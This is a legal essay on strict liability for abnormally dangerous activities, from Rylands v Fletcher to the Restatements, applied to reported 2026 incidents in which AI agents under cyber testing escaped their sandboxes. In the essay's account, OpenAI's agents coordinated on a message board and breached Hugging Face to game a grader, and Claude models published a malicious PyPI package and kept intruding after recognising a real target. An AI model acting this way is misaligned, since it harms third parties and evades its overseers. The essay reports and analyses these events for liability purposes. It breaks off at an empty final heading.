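# Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activities and AI Systems with Offensive Cyber Capability

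## Strict liability and the legal tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it. In the United States it is mainly state law, most of it made by judges case by case. Under the ordinary rule for accidents, called negligence, the injured person recovers only by proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same situation. American courts instead apply strict liability to a short list of activities, with blasting as the standard example. The defendant must then pay without any proof of carelessness, even if nobody could reasonably have done more to prevent the accident. Lawyers call these activities "abnormally dangerous" or, in older books, "ultrahazardous".

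Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can now find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems. This offensive cyber capability has made it a practical question whether building and running some AI systems should count as abnormally dangerous. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that developing and releasing frontier models "could conceivably qualify" if the models became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, but warns that courts are slow to add to the list of such activities. A court would apply tests developed in disputes over reservoirs, dynamite and railway tank cars.

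### What a plaintiff must prove

A plaintiff in negligence must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is one the law compensates. Duty is seldom the obstacle in cases of bodily injury or property damage. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure the person or property of anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk. Breach is harder to establish. Courts look to precedent, expert opinion and industry custom, and they often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness.

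Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose a blasting contractor's work carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 million loss to the neighbors, an expected loss of $20,000. Heavy mats costing $5,000 would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $10,000, so reasonable care requires them. Removing the other 1 percent would cost $50,000, five times what it would save, so reasonable care does not require it. The $10,000 of expected loss that remains after reasonable care is the residual risk, which the neighbors bear under negligence and the contractor bears under strict liability.

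Strict liability removes breach, the second of the four elements, but keeps the other three. Under the Illinois Courts' official jury instruction, the amount of care is irrelevant, but the plaintiff must still show that the activity was a proximate cause of the damage, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count it. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, a case that Open Casebook carries, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities but sent the case back because the two sides still disagreed about whether the blasting had damaged the homeowners' house.

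Under the ordinary negligence rule, some blameless people go without compensation. In 2012 a ram knocked down Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington State, and kept butting him for as long as half an hour. He spent 16 days in hospital. The ram belonged to a friend, whom Rhodes refused to accuse of negligence, and it had shown no sign of viciousness before. Rhodes asked the courts to make the owners of all rams strictly liable. The state's Court of Appeals declined in 2015, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, because the danger of rams is a normal part of farming and inseparable from their use in breeding. Animals have their own strict liability rules, but the reasoning is similar to that for dangerous activities, where a risk that everybody has long lived with stays under negligence even if it is serious.

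### From a flooded mine to "ultrahazardous" activities

The modern doctrine began with a dispute over a reservoir in Lancashire. Two mill owners had an engineer and a contractor build it near Thomas Fletcher's coal mine, above disused mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The builders found the shafts but failed to take proper care over them, and the mill owners did not know of any weakness. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's mine. Fletcher lost in the first court but won in the second, where Mr Justice Blackburn held that a landowner who gathers something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" bears the risk of its escape. Blackburn allowed a few excuses, such as the victim's own fault or an act of God, but did not include reasonable care.

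The House of Lords upheld that decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cranworth stated most plainly that liability was strict, holding the defendant responsible for the damage "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but tied liability to a "non-natural use" of land. He reasoned that Fletcher would have had no complaint if the water had accumulated through ordinary use of the land and then run down into the mine. The phrase "non-natural use" gave later judges a way to narrow the rule, because they could treat almost any established use of land as natural.

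English courts used the rule freely, but it declined in the twentieth century "almost to the point of extinction", according to Estates Gazette, a British property journal. Brennan's teaching material for an English tort textbook gives the later definition of non-natural use as a special use that increases the danger to others and is more than an ordinary use of the land. Statutes now cover much of the hazardous activity that the rule might once have reached. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a water pipe serving a block of flats had leaked and washed away the embankment under a gas main. The House of Lords held that piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. It considered abolishing the rule but kept it in a much reduced form, for extraordinary uses that carry an exceptionally high risk if something escapes.

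Australia went further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where the High Court absorbed *Rylands* into negligence. Sparks from a contractor's welding had set fire to insulating material, and the fire destroyed a tenant's frozen vegetables. The court held that someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto land owes neighbors a duty of care that hiring a contractor does not discharge. The authority was therefore liable for the contractor's carelessness. Australian law is no longer strict in that respect, because liability requires that someone was careless.

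American law developed differently. In *Exner v. Sherman Power Construction Co.* (1931), a federal appeals court imposed absolute liability for damage done by stored dynamite. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, was then compiling its first Restatement of tort law. A Restatement summarizes common law rules, and courts often follow it, but it binds them only where they adopt it. According to a 1978 Alaska Supreme Court opinion on Justia, the drafters preserved the *Exner* rule and drew from it and *Rylands* a general rule of strict liability for any "ultrahazardous" activity. An activity was ultrahazardous if it carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not remove and if it was not a matter of common usage.

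Under the common usage test, an activity that is widespread enough in the community should not carry strict liability. The drafters accepted that explosives are necessary to many public and private works, but counted them as uncommon because comparatively few people make, store, carry or use them. On this reading, an activity can benefit everyone and still be uncommon if few people engage in it.

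### Six factors or two conditions

The Second Restatement, whose relevant volume appeared in 1977, replaced "ultrahazardous" with "abnormally dangerous". Its section 519 states the principle: whoever carries on such an activity is liable for the resulting harm to people, land or belongings despite having used the utmost care. Section 520 then lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

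- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to others or their property;
- (b) how likely it is that the harm, if it comes, will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity falls outside common usage;
- (e) whether the activity is inappropriate to its location;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh these six factors together. The official commentary does not require all six, but one alone is ordinarily not enough. Great danger by itself is not enough either, as Justice Pearson explained in his concurrence in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co* (Cetient), a Washington case about natural gas pipes. He quoted the commentary's remark that people commonly call an activity ultrahazardous because of factors (a), (b) and (c), but that liability does not depend on those three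 alone. Pearson would have refused strict liability even if reasonable care could not have made the gas pipes safe.

The Third Restatement, in a volume published in 2010, reduced the list to two conditions. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is ..." and is not an activity of common usage. This is roughly the 1930s test, with reasonable care in place of the utmost care.

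Factor (c) of the older test refers to reasonable care without specifying whose. Section 20 refers to reasonable care "by all actors", which covers everyone whose conduct bears on the accident, including third parties and victims. If a danger persists only because other people are careless, the activity does not meet the first condition, even if the defendant could have done little about it. This wording is much better for defendants whose accidents usually involve someone else's mistake.

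In other respects the newer test is more favorable to plaintiffs. It drops location and value to the community as separate factors. Simons compares the two texts in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) and quotes the newer commentary, under which the value that people derive from an activity "is not a direct factor", so a defendant can no longer escape strict liability by arguing that the activity is worthwhile.

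Blasting shows how the tests differ. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage and, the trial court found, wrecked it. The owner, Ann Spano, and a customer whose car was inside sued without trying to prove negligence. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), reprinted by Open Casebook, New York's highest court overturned an 1893 rule that required proof of negligence unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the damaged property. Chief Judge Fuld reasoned that blasting carries a substantial risk no matter how careful the blaster is. The 1893 court had worried about hindering the improvement of land. Fuld answered that the dispute was over whether the blaster or the innocent neighbor should pay for the damage, not whether the blasting should stop.

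Section 20 is easy to apply to those facts because the risk of physical harm is plain, care does not remove it, and few people blast. Under section 520, the contractors would have two more arguments. The tunnel was public work for the Board of Water Supply, which helps them on factor (f), and a city's tunnel has to run near the city, which helps a little on factor (e). They would probably still lose, because they were blasting in a built-up part of Brooklyn and the first four factors are against them. The result could be different for a quarry in nearly empty country that employs half the county and one day damages a lone cabin by blasting. Place and value would both favor the quarry, and a judge weighing six factors could require the cabin's owner to prove negligence. Under section 20, the quarry's value would not count directly, and its remoteness would count only if it made the risk of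 harm less than highly significant.

The Alaska Supreme Court faced this difficulty in the 1978 case *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance*, which arose from the explosion of a storage magazine. The court declined to apply the six factors to explosives because they contained no fixed rule for them, and it kept absolute liability. It saw no reason why a homesteader in a remote part of the state should have a weaker claim than a city resident when a blast destroyed their home, since the loss in either case was a cost of the explosives business.

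Both tests keep the requirement that an activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018), an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that the notion of a common activity is so broad that very few activities would clearly count as uncommon, and he finds no other country that limits strict liability in this way. Shavell (2024) calls the requirement a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability, however much harm the activity does. This is an argument for changing the law, and a trial judge who has adopted either Restatement cannot act on it.

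### Which test applies, and who applies it

Most courts that follow a Restatement here still use the Second. Maine adopted sections 519 and 520 in *Dyer*, and a Maryland opinion in an appeal over pile driving at Baltimore's Inner Harbor treats the same sections as the current expression of the doctrine. The Third Restatement's test is simpler to state, but it is law only in states that have adopted it, and a lawyer with a new kind of claim should expect to argue all six factors in section 520. A few courts have used their own standards. Courts applying Iowa and Georgia law reached opposite results on the rail transport of hazardous materials, and neither relied on the Restatement.

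The judge, rather than the jury, usually decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as the commentary to section 520 recommends. This makes sense because a ruling that blasting is abnormally dangerous sets a rule for every blaster in the state, whereas a finding that a driver ran a red light settles only one lawsuit. The ruling also rests on general facts about the activity (how often it goes wrong, how well precautions work, what the alternatives are), which a court can often take from books and reports. If those facts are seriously disputed, the judge can hold a hearing with witnesses. Practice varies, and Arkansas, for example, has treated the question as one of fact. Even where the judge decides it, the jury still decides whether the activity caused the damage and how much the damage is worth.

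### Limits on recovery

Section 519 limits strict liability to the kind of harm whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian, the dynamite has nothing to do with the injury, so the pedestrian must prove that the driver was careless. The Washington Supreme Court applied this limit in a less obvious case, *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954). Blasting for a logging road had frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their kittens. The court rejected the farmer's strict liability claim, reasoning that blasting is dangerous because of flying rock and shock waves, and that the nervousness of mink is not part of that danger.

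The Third Restatement also limits strict liability to physical harm, which matters a good deal when the damage is to data or to a bank balance. Under section 24, people cannot use strict liability if they came into contact with the activity, or close to it, to get some benefit from it. A customer who walks onto a blasting site to collect cheap stone has only a negligence claim if the blast injures him, while a neighbor across the road can still claim in strict liability. The same section exempts a defendant who carries on the activity because the law requires it.

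The Second Restatement handles some of the same cases through assumption of risk, the defense that a plaintiff knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. The Illinois instruction has optional wording for this defense, but its drafters express no opinion on whether the defense defeats the claim or only reduces the damages.

Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable despite the unexpected intervention of an animal, a force of nature, or a third person who acts innocently, negligently or recklessly. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the Restatement leaves open whether the defendant is also liable when a third person intervenes intentionally.

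### A chemical spill outside Chicago

The best-known application of the six factors went against strict liability. On January 2, 1979, American Cyanamid, a large chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, an ingredient of acrylic fibers and plastics, is toxic, flammable and possibly carcinogenic. A week later the car reached a switching yard just south of Chicago, on its way to New Jersey. Workers there saw fluid gushing from the bottom outlet, where the lid had broken, and took two hours to stop the leak. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people from nearby homes, according to the trial judge's opinion (*Memorandum and Order*, Leagle). At most about a quarter of the load had escaped, but Illinois ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt, the small railroad that ran the yard, to decontaminate the site, at a cost of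 $981,022.75.

The railroad sued Cyanamid to get the money back. It claimed that Cyanamid had maintained the car negligently and, separately, that shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through greater Chicago was abnormally dangerous. The trial judge accepted the second claim without a trial. According to ELR's summary of his ruling, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), he gave weight to the homes beside the yard and thought the chemical so dangerous that the risk was great even if a spill was unlikely.

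In 1990 the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed him. Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the opinion, which Open Casebook reproduces in full. He began with *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down by accident in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that ran to rescue him trampled the crop. The balloonist had not been careless, because no one could then steer a balloon to a chosen spot, but he still had to pay for the damage. Posner found all six factors in that case and used it to explain what they have in common. Negligence is the starting point, and it works well where care prevents accidents. Where care cannot prevent them, people can still reduce the risk by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Strict liability gives them a reason to do so, which negligence does not, because under negligence a careful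 defendant pays nothing however much of the activity he carries on.

On this view factor (c) comes first, and the Indiana Harbor Belt failed on it. Acrylonitrile does not eat through the valves of a well-kept tank car, so the leak must have come from carelessness by the company that leased out the car, Cyanamid, the railroad that had hauled it north, the Indiana Harbor Belt for not noticing the broken lid, or several of them. Posner wrote that the danger of a spill is negligible if all of them take care, and that the threat of negligence liability is enough to make them do so. The trial judge had found that carrying large quantities of anything involves an inevitable risk. Posner called that a truism, since "anything can happen", and asked instead how likely such an accident was when the actor used due care.

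Posner then reasoned that strict liability could lead shippers to send their chemicals around big cities. But railway hubs are in cities, and Chicago's yards handled the third-highest volume of hazardous shipments in the country. A detour may mean a longer trip over worse track, which makes an accident more likely even if it makes the consequences smaller. A ruling for strict liability would also have been hard to limit to acrylonitrile. The chemical ranked fifty-third for danger on a list of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the greatest volume, and the railroad's lawyer conceded that her argument covered the 52 above it and quite possibly the 72 below. It also didn't matter to Posner that Cyanamid was a huge company and the plaintiff a small one, because the purpose was to choose the rule that best controls this class of accident.

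The chemical industry had warned the court that losing the case would bring devastating costs. Posner pointed out that this contradicted the industry's own argument that care prevents nearly all spills, because strict liability would then add little to what careful companies pay. Anyone who argues both that an activity is safe in careful hands and that strict liability would ruin it makes the same contradiction.

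Posner was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, so his opinion binds no state court, and he stressed that the railroad had offered no evidence for its side. His confidence in negligence law also assumes that plaintiffs can prove negligence. He mentioned *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which the Washington Supreme Court imposed strict liability after a gasoline truck exploded and killed a driver, partly because the explosion had destroyed any evidence of carelessness. The evidence in the Chicago yard had survived, but the railroad still had to prove which of four possible culprits, including itself, had been at fault. Posner sent the negligence claim back for trial and said he hoped the parties would settle.

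Posner also relied on Cyanamid's role as the manufacturer. He wrote that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities", and the activity here was the railways' transport of acrylonitrile through populated areas. A manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. Posner accepted that there would have been an argument for holding Cyanamid strictly liable if it could feasibly have switched to a less hazardous chemical for the same purposes. He left open how strong that argument would be, because nobody in the case had suggested that such a chemical existed.

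## Unauthorized intrusions by AI systems in 2026

In July 2026, two leading AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computers during tests, OpenAI on July 21 and Anthropic on July 30. Both had told their models to attack practice targets, and neither had told them to attack the businesses they reached. Judge Posner faulted the railroad in the acrylonitrile case for offering no evidence on its side, but a plaintiff who asked a court to treat running hacking-capable AI models as abnormally dangerous could cite these incidents as evidence.

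### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published the first public account of the breach, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company had found an intruder in part of its production infrastructure, the live machines that serve its users. It had concluded that the intruder was a system of AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, but it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI said that they were its own. On August 26, OpenAI published its full account, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day.

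OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from one another. But every agent could fetch software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, and the agents escaped their sandboxes through that server.

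METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents to a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. In its first statement, OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the August report describes it as a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents matter if a court distinguishes prototypes from products. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

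OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its commercial products use classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and standing instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The test agents had none of these safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. METR did not test the classifiers but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

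### Warnings before the breach

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package server. In one of the first notes, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. By May 26, some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

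Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents continued until their traffic knocked out the server on July 4. OpenAI then found the takeover, took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog. It restarted its cyber tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt server on July 8.

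A plaintiff suing in negligence would start with these weeks because they bear directly on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What the agents did and took

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered one another on a new improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work by handing out assignments, and others gave up their chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group.

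On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web, and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, first to obtain the company's own credentials and then to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints part of Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

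By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets for the site) and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and posted some of what they took on public pages, some of it encrypted. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

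Hugging Face still had to spend money and staff time on the clean-up. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and had staff responding around the clock. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analyzing the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, meaning one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Its disclosure does not include the total cost.

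The agents also took full control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored stolen material in a user's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows OpenAI's later corrections, in which the company reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. The account owners could argue that OpenAI's agents used their property without permission, but they would have much less loss to prove than Hugging Face.

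### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort real signals from noise. The company shut the agents out on July 13 and reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 17, the day after the public disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The decisive alert came on July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged a break-in at OpenAI itself. Agents running on a different internal model had gained control of machines in its research environment and read 956 stored secrets. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They called Hugging Face on July 20, twelve days after the agents had returned to the internet and a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones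 it had already replaced. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim, though made in hindsight, supports an argument that a workable precaution was available.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. METR treats this as a cause of the agents' search for shortcuts.

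OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's explanation is more specific and better supported by the transcripts. The agents worked out how to generate the hidden strings within hours, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted the strings on the first night and received full marks.

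The agents' instructions had told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was unethical and outside their task. Hugging Face has not accused OpenAI of bad faith. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither negligence nor strict liability requires malice, so these remarks would give OpenAI little protection against either claim.

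METR's findings deserve a good deal of weight, but the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The findings therefore omit most of what a court would need to decide the central question in a negligence case, whether OpenAI had been careful. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates that the review covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

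On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since narrowed its research systems' internet access and connected its monitors to a round-the-clock paging system. Staff who are paged must normally pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, about one in 23,500, resulted in unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, halted all its cyber tests that day, and notified the organizations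 on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden item. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, and neither checked. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that it applies to released models but had kept the models' safety training.

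In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the practice machine, found the real company and broke in. They took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

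The second incident spread further, although it began with a single run. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials captured there to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026.

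An internal research model caused the third incident. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application using basic methods, then stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, but it explains less about the four runs in which Opus continued after recognizing a real company. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the newest model decided to stop, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It presented this as the custom of a blameless postmortem, an internal review that looks for causes rather than culprits, so the statement does not admit legal fault.

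According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, Anthropic also temporarily halted some AI training, strengthened its security and reorganized. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but said they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. METR mentions further incidents, in which other companies' agents improvised message boards. Dubach notes that OpenAI has described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

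### Facts for a court

The table lists what the two developers and Hugging Face have disclosed about each intrusion. All four began in tests that the developers ran for their own purposes, not at a customer's request.

| Intrusion | Model | Safeguards | What failed | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Unreleased research model (about 95% of agents); GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model (about 5%) | Classifiers, production instructions and action review off | OpenAI's sandbox, through flaws in JFrog's software; Hugging Face's dataset processing | Private data, credentials and four code repositories copied; servers rebuilt |
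| Company sharing a fictional target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 | Classifiers and monitoring off; safety training on | Internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed closed | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of production data |
| Security company and other users of PyPI | Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Same connection; a scanner that trusted new packages | Malicious code on 15 systems; one company's credentials taken and its infrastructure entered |
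| Company found by scanning | Internal research model | Same | Same connection; basic security flaws at the victim | One application compromised |

The fourth column would matter under section 20 of the Third Restatement, which concerns the risk that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. OpenAI could point to the Hugging Face users who left credentials on the open web, and Anthropic to victims with weak passwords. Neither argument would excuse the developer's own mistakes in a negligence case. JFrog's position is different because the flaws in its software were previously unknown, and a company can take reasonable care and still ship an undiscovered flaw.

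A plaintiff would have more difficulty with the last column, because neither developer reported any injury or damage to physical property. Anthropic considered the several hundred rows of production data the most serious impact it had found.

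## The case for strict liability

Under current law, a victim who sued over one of these intrusions would probably have to prove that the developer was careless. Three American writers argue that the victim should not have to, because at least some AI work should be classed, like blasting, as abnormally dangerous. They differ on which work qualifies and why.

### Three reasons for designation

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the broadest proposal. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would have courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems in general as abnormally dangerous. His main worry is catastrophe, including human extinction, and he treats hacking as one of several possible causes. A shorter statement of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI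 Risk*, limits it to systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties", which would leave out most ordinary software. He accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would greatly extend existing law. The 2024 paper is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives its title there as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

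In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to the owner of a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, the owner has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions. Weil sees developers as similar because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its makers intend, so a developer can follow every established practice and still leave a large risk. In his example, the developer of a model that could contribute to a major cyberattack might install the best available safeguards, and someone might still use the model to shut down a big city's power grid. The responsible choice could be to hold the model back until safeguards improve, and Weil wants developers who release it anyway to bear the cost of the harm.

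Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* uses the breach as a real example and lists the precautions OpenAI had taken: written rules forbidding such conduct, training meant to make the models follow them, and an isolated test environment. None of these looked obviously careless to Weil, and they still failed. But he wrote in July, before the August accounts described the June 27 alert and the advice to let the run continue. If a jury found that decision careless, the breach would look more like the acrylonitrile spill, which ordinary care would have prevented, and it would be poor evidence of the risk that remains when a developer is careful.

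*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) focuses on the danger to digital infrastructure, meaning the networks, servers and online services that other people depend on. Porcaro takes his premises from the developers' own account of their models, which is that the models are quickly getting better at exploiting weaknesses in software and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect, because a model accepts free-form text and does not always respond to the same text in the same way. He concludes that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that "cannot be fully mitigated", and compares it to dynamite and nuclear waste.

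As worded, that conclusion is too weak for either Restatement. Almost every activity carries some risk that nobody can fully remove, which is why Judge Posner dismissed the same point about chemical shipments as a truism. A court would want to know that the remaining risk is large. Porcaro's evidence that intrusions keep happening is stronger. Besides the OpenAI breaches, he cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that a model under evaluation had tried to break into the institute's own systems to find answers to an impossible task. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents the day after he published. But all of these incidents happened in tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off some of their usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often a model with all its safeguards on would do the same.

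Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability because the people who build AI systems admit that they do not fully know what the systems will do or how they reach their results. She compares AI to nuclear power, which Congress described in 1946 as a field with "unknown factors". Engineers came to understand nuclear power well, but Henson expects AI to become harder to predict as it grows more complex.

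Henson's worked example comes from health care, not hacking. American hospitals were using software to choose which patients should get extra care, and it ranked them by expected cost rather than medical need. Black patients had historically spent less on care, partly because they had less access to it, so the software passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. After researchers reported the problem, they and the manufacturer changed what the software predicted and cut the bias by 84 percent. Henson treats the other 16 percent as risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate. She counts three of section 520's six factors in favor of strict liability: a high risk, serious harm, and the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk. If anything, her figures suggest that reasonable care could eliminate it, since a single change removed most of the bias and she does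 not show that further changes would have failed.

For AI cases, Henson would drop common usage and location from the test. She would ask instead whether the harm was unforeseeable even to someone taking reasonable care, and if it was, that alone could decide the case. But section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk, and Henson accepts that there is no adequate reason for strict liability where a person neither knew nor should have known that the conduct was harmful. Foreseeability is easier to show for hacking. OpenAI ran ExploitGym because it expected its models to be able to break into computers, though it did not predict which ones they would attack. A tiger's keeper can likewise foresee the danger without knowing whom the tiger will bite.

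The three proposals would therefore cover different things. Weil's could reach a model that helps to build a biological weapon, even if the model has never been used to attack a computer system. Porcaro's covers danger to computer systems, and would hold the companies that host models liable together with the models' users. Henson's considers particular uses of AI one at a time, and only where they injure people, land or property.

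### Proving that a developer was careless

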